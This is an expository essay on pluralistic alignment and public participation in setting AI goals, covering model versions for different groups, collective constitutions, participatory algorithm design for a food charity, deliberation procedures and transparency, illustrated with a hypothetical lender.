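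Versions of a model can differ in several ways. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews research on models that represent a range of human views. It distinguishes three aims, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of views that people support. The model would describe the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are.
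- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully following a perspective that someone specifies. Asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would reason from that priority.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three views, so would the model's answers.

Overton pluralism suits advice and political questions, but not decisions that allow only one outcome, such as whether to grant a loan. Distributional pluralism resembles the random draw, so someone who asks only once may hear only one view. Separate versions depend on steerable pluralism because each version has to follow its users' goals closely.

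A model can also look pluralistic without representing anybody well. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose a certain option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall share of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Evidence on how well models represent particular groups is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works and found that only 29 both pursued one of the three aims and tested it against a real population. These 29 included 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only four of Overton pluralism. None of the four examined whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group, such as renters or seasonal workers.

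Somebody also has to decide which version each person gets. Guessing from a person's age or occupation invites stereotypes, and the jury experiment showed how much people in the same group can differ. Letting users choose is safer, but they may not know that they need something a version leaves out. An applicant who doesn't know that her file contains a mistake might choose answer A, which leaves out the appeal.

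### Where separate versions fail

Making separate models doesn't settle who gets a scarce resource. Suppose the lender has enough money for 100 loans and gives renters and seasonal workers separate models, each with its own threshold. If the renters' model approves 80 applicants and the workers' model approves 70 others, 50 of them can't have a loan. The lender needs a rule for choosing between the two groups, which brings back the dispute over goals. The problem is worse with donated hearts, because two patients can't share one.

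In a shared space such as an online forum, a member can use a strict filter to hide insults from her own screen, but other members will still see a false accusation about her. They may believe it, and she may not find out in time to reply. The forum has to decide whether the accusation stays up for everyone.

A version that suits its user can also harm third parties. A borrower might want a chatbot that helps her overstate her income, and a landlord might want one that writes misleading letters to tenants. Both would be very satisfied with versions that did this, but those versions would harm the lender and the tenants.

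Offering several versions therefore requires someone to decide how far they may differ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a standard under which shared goals should be justifiable to every stakeholder on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. The same standard could apply to limits on how far versions differ. Tenants could reasonably reject a rule that lets landlords deceive them. The standard helps less with car-free streets, because reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh a quiet street against a shorter drive.

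LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that a transparent and nearly faultless system can still serve one group to the detriment of another. He wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He thinks people need lasting institutions to set the system's objectives and to let those affected contest them.

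The limits can still allow some choice. A regulator could let the lender offer long or short answers, in whatever tone its customers like, as long as every version tells refused applicants that they can appeal. Most of the raters would consider that notice unnecessary, including some who would later need it.

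## Deciding together which goals a model should serve

A voting rule can only combine the preferences people already have. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and information, and may change their minds, before anyone counts votes or revises the model. For example, the raters who saw no need to tell refused applicants about appeals might think differently after hearing from Rosa, whose file had the wrong income. The procedures that researchers and companies have tried differ in how much discussion they include and how far the model's owner must follow the result.

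### Models that vote on food deliveries

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations that can use it. The charity's staff chose a recipient for each donation and often made the convenient choice, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poor neighbourhoods might be fairer, but it could mean longer drives. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build a program to balance these aims.

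Each participant built a model of her own priorities.

1. She chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in eight respects, including travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation.
2. A computer fitted a model to her choices, which gave each factor a weight and scored recipients by the weighted sum.
3. She wrote a scoring rule of her own for the same factors and tried it on a few new pairs.
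4. If her views had changed, she answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, and the computer refitted its model.
5. She looked at the cases where the fitted model and her own rule disagreed, and picked one of them to represent her.

Of the 15 participants who finished, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. Another eight left early, mostly after the comparisons, and the program used their fitted models. When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by Borda count. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

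The exercise changed some people's minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter. A staff member learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. Another participant wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, although her answers to the comparisons had favoured short drives. She chose the model built from her answers because she thought it better reflected what mattered in practice. The priorities the researchers recorded therefore depended partly on how they asked about them.

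Participants did most of this work alone, though five attended a one-hour workshop on how to combine the models. The researchers interviewed the other participants. All but one participant thought that votes should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each of the eight recipient organisations.

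The researchers then ran the program on records of 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff's choices | Program's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to the half of recipients that got the least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the program spread donations more evenly without longer drives. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepts, but not for every practical limit that staff faced. *WeBuildAI* also compares the program only with the staff's manual choices and with random ones. A program that the staff designed alone might have done just as well, so the results don't show that participation caused the improvement.

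### A public vote on a chatbot's principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on written principles for a language model. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region but couldn't match it by race. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

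Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and the participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no written principle could give the model a way to report anything.

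Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by how well it did in both:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723.

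*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. If 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, nearly 80% of participants support it, but it scores 0.54 and fails. A statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed. But the score protects only the groups the computer found. Suppose 5% of each group have a disability, and all of them reject a statement everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and passes easily.

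The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. A participant whose statement made it into the constitution therefore couldn't find out whether it had affected the model's behavior.

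The experiment had a small effect on a commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a report on public input to its written rules, the Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI found that these rankings mostly agreed with those the Model Spec implied. It drafted possible amendments based on the disagreements and adopted some of them.

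*WeBuildAI* distinguishes direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which designers interpret the input and decide how to use it. OpenAI's survey was mediated, because the company chose the questions, interpreted the disagreements and decided which amendments to accept. The American experiment was closer to direct participation because a formula selected the principles, but researchers moderated the statements beforehand and merged similar ones by hand afterwards.

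Neither exercise included much deliberation. Polis users could read a statement they disliked, but they couldn't ask its author for a reason, and OpenAI's participants ranked answers individually.

### Discussion through an AI mediator

A conversation among 1,000 people is hard to organise, and a language model might help. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested one as a mediator with several thousand people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and used a voting rule to pick one. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards.

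A lender could use a mediator like this to let hundreds of applicants discuss its threshold. But people can move closer together because they have heard good reasons or because a smoothly written statement hides their disagreements. Whoever runs the mediator chooses its instructions, and a lender might prefer statements that commit it to little. Participants should be able to read one another's original opinions and reject the final statement.

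### Whose objection should count

The people a model affects have the most obvious claim to a say in its goals, because they live with the results and often know things that its designers don't. Meg Young, who researches technology governance, argues that their insight should direct development towards the problems they identify. But affected people can have opposing interests and reason to favour themselves. A lower threshold for loan approval helps applicants who score 0.74 but may raise interest rates for those who score 0.95. *WeBuildAI* argues that participants could hardly gain by misstating their priorities, since each participant's model votes on many unpredictable deliveries. That seems too optimistic, because a food pantry with 500 clients can expect to gain from any rule that favours large organisations.

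The people who ate the food took no part in the project, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. According to Lee and colleagues, the charity had no contact details for these people, and they generally didn't know how the deliveries worked. Their unfamiliarity with the deliveries is a good reason to brief them before asking for their views, but it doesn't make their interests less important. The researchers planned to include them later, after some teaching.

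Experts can claim a say because they know which options would work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a study of a public-service algorithm in which municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups were invited to take part because of their expertise. An ombudsman who has read hundreds of complaints can recognise a pattern that no single resident would see. But expertise gives people more authority on facts than on goals. A statistician can calculate how many more borrowers would default if the lender lowered its threshold to 0.7, but she is no better qualified than Rosa to judge how many defaults are acceptable.

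Owners have a claim to a say in a model's goals because they lose money when it makes mistakes, are legally responsible for those mistakes and have to keep the system running. The food charity's participants gave its staff the most votes partly because the staff knew the whole operation. A lender that loses money on every extra loan may stop lending altogether, which would help nobody. The lender is therefore entitled to a say over what it can afford, but it should have to support its claims with its accounts. A city that runs a model on its residents' behalf has a weaker claim of this kind, because it is spending the residents' money.

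*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that systems combining models from many contributors could weight people's votes by how much they contributed. This would reward useful work but also give more say to people with data and spare time, who may have little at stake.

The lender could handle these claims separately rather than put them all to one vote. It could accept factual objections from anyone with evidence, have experts estimate the effects of each proposal, and let a panel of borrowers and applicants choose among the options the lender can afford.

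### Fair procedures under moral disagreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives a general argument for deciding goals by a fair procedure. No one can prove a moral theory to everyone else, so developers who build their own theory into a powerful system impose it on people who have reason to reject it. But people with different moral beliefs can still agree on fair terms for living together. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory.

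He considers several ways of finding them. Developers could start from what many moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, an idea he takes from Rawls. Or they could let people vote. For the lender, the second approach means asking which threshold someone would choose without knowing whether she was a shareholder, a homeowner or a seasonal worker. She would have to consider everyone's losses, but that might not settle which threshold to choose. A cautious person would worry most about ending up as the worst-off applicant, while another might choose the threshold with the best average result.

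Huang and colleagues explain the argument that a fair process gives no party an arbitrary advantage, so people may accept the result even if they disagree with the principles. They present their own method as one attempt at such a process, since every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote. But the researchers also decided who could take part, which statements to remove and how many to accept, and equal votes don't make those decisions fair.

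Another difficulty is that people disagree about procedures as well as morality, though they may still agree that some advantages are arbitrary. The food charity's staff had five times as many votes each as the recipient organisations, but participants from every group had helped to set those weights. The same arrangement would look worse if the staff had chosen it themselves. The people who ate the food, however, had no part in setting the weights.

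### Consensus or lasting dispute

Supporters of deliberation often hope that it will end in agreement. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher most closely associated with this view, thought that a discussion should aim for a conclusion that everyone could accept because it had the better argument behind it. Chantal Mouffe disagrees in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000). She argues that every consensus leaves somebody out and that calling it reasonable makes the exclusion harder to challenge. She wants an "agonistic" politics, in which opponents keep fighting for their views but accept each other's right to do so.

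In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) want people who assess a system to engage in "conflictual plurality", which means linking opposing views and thinking through them together. They arrange values in a circle, with conflicting ones such as privacy and explainability on opposite sides, so that a group can see what it would give up by favoring one value over another. But they still expect the group to settle these conflicts through negotiation.

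In the vote on the chatbot's principles, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, and the selection rule left out every statement that sharply divided the two groups. Selecting for consensus therefore produced a constitution that gave the least guidance on the subjects where people most needed a rule. The model still has to answer questions about those subjects, and its answers depend on other parts of its training that nobody voted on.

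Mouffe's view also poses a practical difficulty, because the lender needs a threshold while the argument continues. It could adopt 0.7 for a year, publish the objections of those who wanted 0.5 or 0.8, and announce when the panel will reconsider. Keeping the dispute open is easy here because changing a threshold takes minutes. It would be much harder if each change meant retraining a large model. Frequent reviews would also favour people with the stamina to attend them all.

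### What city officials expect to go wrong

Alfrink and colleagues showed Amsterdam civil servants a film in which a camera car detects rubbish in the street, residents contest its mistakes, and the city improves the system in response. In interviews, the civil servants foresaw 13 obstacles to making camera cars contestable in this way.

Several officials worried about what they called reporting inequality. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than residents of poorer ones and get better service as a result. A car that checks every street could correct this, but if residents' complaints could change how the car worked, affluent neighbourhoods might regain their advantage. Other officials thought the city could still act on a single complaint if the change would help most residents.

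The officials had similar doubts about who takes part in consultations. The city sometimes pays people to take part, but it still struggles to recruit beyond the "usual suspects". It could also hold events at festivals and community centres. Those who take part represent only themselves and aren't accountable to anyone for their decisions. Some officials thought that people with more influence should have more obligations.

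Even a good objection may reach someone who can't act on it. A complaint about a camera car may concern the policy behind it, which the developers have no power to change. When voters elect a new council, the city updates its policies but doesn't routinely update the software that carries them out. If a company supplies the system, the contract typically runs for three years, and the city may have to wait for the next one to add requirements. Staff are also short of time. One official said colleagues who handle freedom of information requests were two years behind.

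Alfrink and colleagues conclude that a public system needs five routes for objections. Residents should be able to appeal a decision, help develop the system, and help make the policy. The city should also look for patterns in appeals and report them to both its developers and its policy-makers. The researchers found that Amsterdam concentrated on appeals and participation in development, which leaves residents with little influence over policy.

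Ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, so they knew more about pilot projects than about systems in daily use. The researchers did not interview residents, who might have named different obstacles.

### Participation without power

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make its system look legitimate. They add that participation is work, and that companies often use it without recognising or paying for it. Birhane and colleagues also worry that organisations will co-opt participation, and their *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how it can serve very different aims, from improving a system to helping marginalised communities challenge those with power over them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that the field has no shared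 principles for telling participatory projects apart or holding them to account.

A company can learn from consultation even if it keeps the final decision. OpenAI, for example, amended its rules after its survey. Consultation helps when the company hadn't known what people thought, but not when it understands an objection and rejects it because accepting it would cost money.

Greater trust also does not show that participants had any power. After the food project, many participants trusted the charity more and sympathised with its staff, but an organisation that wanted only a better reputation would welcome the same result. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still considered the program fair. Showing people one another's models gave her a reason for her opinion of the charity, whether it improved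 or worsened.

Organised groups can also outweigh people who stay silent, as they can in appeals. Inviting a random sample helps, because people don't have to hear about the consultation or push to get in. But if seasonal workers made up 3% of the population, a sample of 1,000 adults would include only about 30 of them, so the lender would need to invite more and give them time to prepare. The organiser has to pay people for attending, or those who can't afford a day off will refuse.

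*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible outcomes may cause "participation fatigue". Asking people less often and reporting what changed would help. Models that vote on people's behalf, as in the food project, also spare them from attending a meeting about each delivery. But a volunteer's model will keep voting for her old priorities after she changes her mind, so she needs an easy way to update it.

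### Preferences that should not guide a model

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to fitting models to people's preferences. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that faithfully represented those countries would endorse hitting children. Kazeev and Phan want developers to set minimum standards that no preference can override. They argue that a model should aim to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Provided it meets the minimum standards, it may adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

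An obvious objection is that nobody elected the people who would set the floor. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that developers who claim to follow public preferences actually follow those of the raters they could afford to hire. They respond to the charge that the floor is merely Western by arguing that each part of it can be tested against something other than people's preferences, such as the facts for accuracy and results for competence.

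That answer works better for accuracy than for physical punishment. Hitting a child at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which results count as competent, so if a parent's goal is obedience, a model could describe the harms honestly and still give advice on physical punishment. They say separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests would remain, but somebody has to choose those limits, and they can't be derived from tests of accuracy or competence. Justifying a ban on such advice requires a moral principle, such as a child's right not to be hit.

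Kazeev and Phan do show that a public vote shouldn't decide everything. A panel of borrowers shouldn't be able to make the lender falsify its estimates or break the law against racial discrimination. Neither a threshold of 0.5 nor one of 0.8 breaches the floor, so the panel can still choose between them. They also want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, so even their proposal needs a procedure for objections.

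### Telling influence from display

Publishing information isn't enough to give people influence. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where people can't understand or use the information, and effective transparency, where they can. They argue that information about a public system should connect to people's lives and to actions they can take. A lender that posted 10,000 pages of minutes from its panel would be transparent only in the nominal sense.

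A more useful lender would state before the first meeting which decisions the panel can make. It would have to answer each objection with reasons by a fixed date, and keep a public record like this imaginary one.

| Objection | Answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model counts a late payment in February as a failure to repay | Accepted, because most of these borrowers catch up by June | The model now predicts repayment by the end of the year | The lender refuses 18% of reliable seasonal workers, down from 30% |
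| The threshold of 0.8 ignores what borrowers gain | Rejected, because a loan to someone with a score of 0.75 loses the lender 0.25 units on average | None | The panel will reconsider in a year |

The union could check the figure of 0.25 against the lender's accounts, or argue that the lender can afford the loss. It could also see whether the lender accepted only objections that cost it nothing. If the lender missed a deadline or gave no real answer, an outside body would need the power to make it reconsider.

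People could also directly test how much influence a group has. The researchers at the food charity could reverse the priorities in the recipient organisations' models, rerun the 1,760 donations and count how many would go somewhere else. If hardly any would, those organisations had almost no power over the deliveries, however fair the process had seemed to them.
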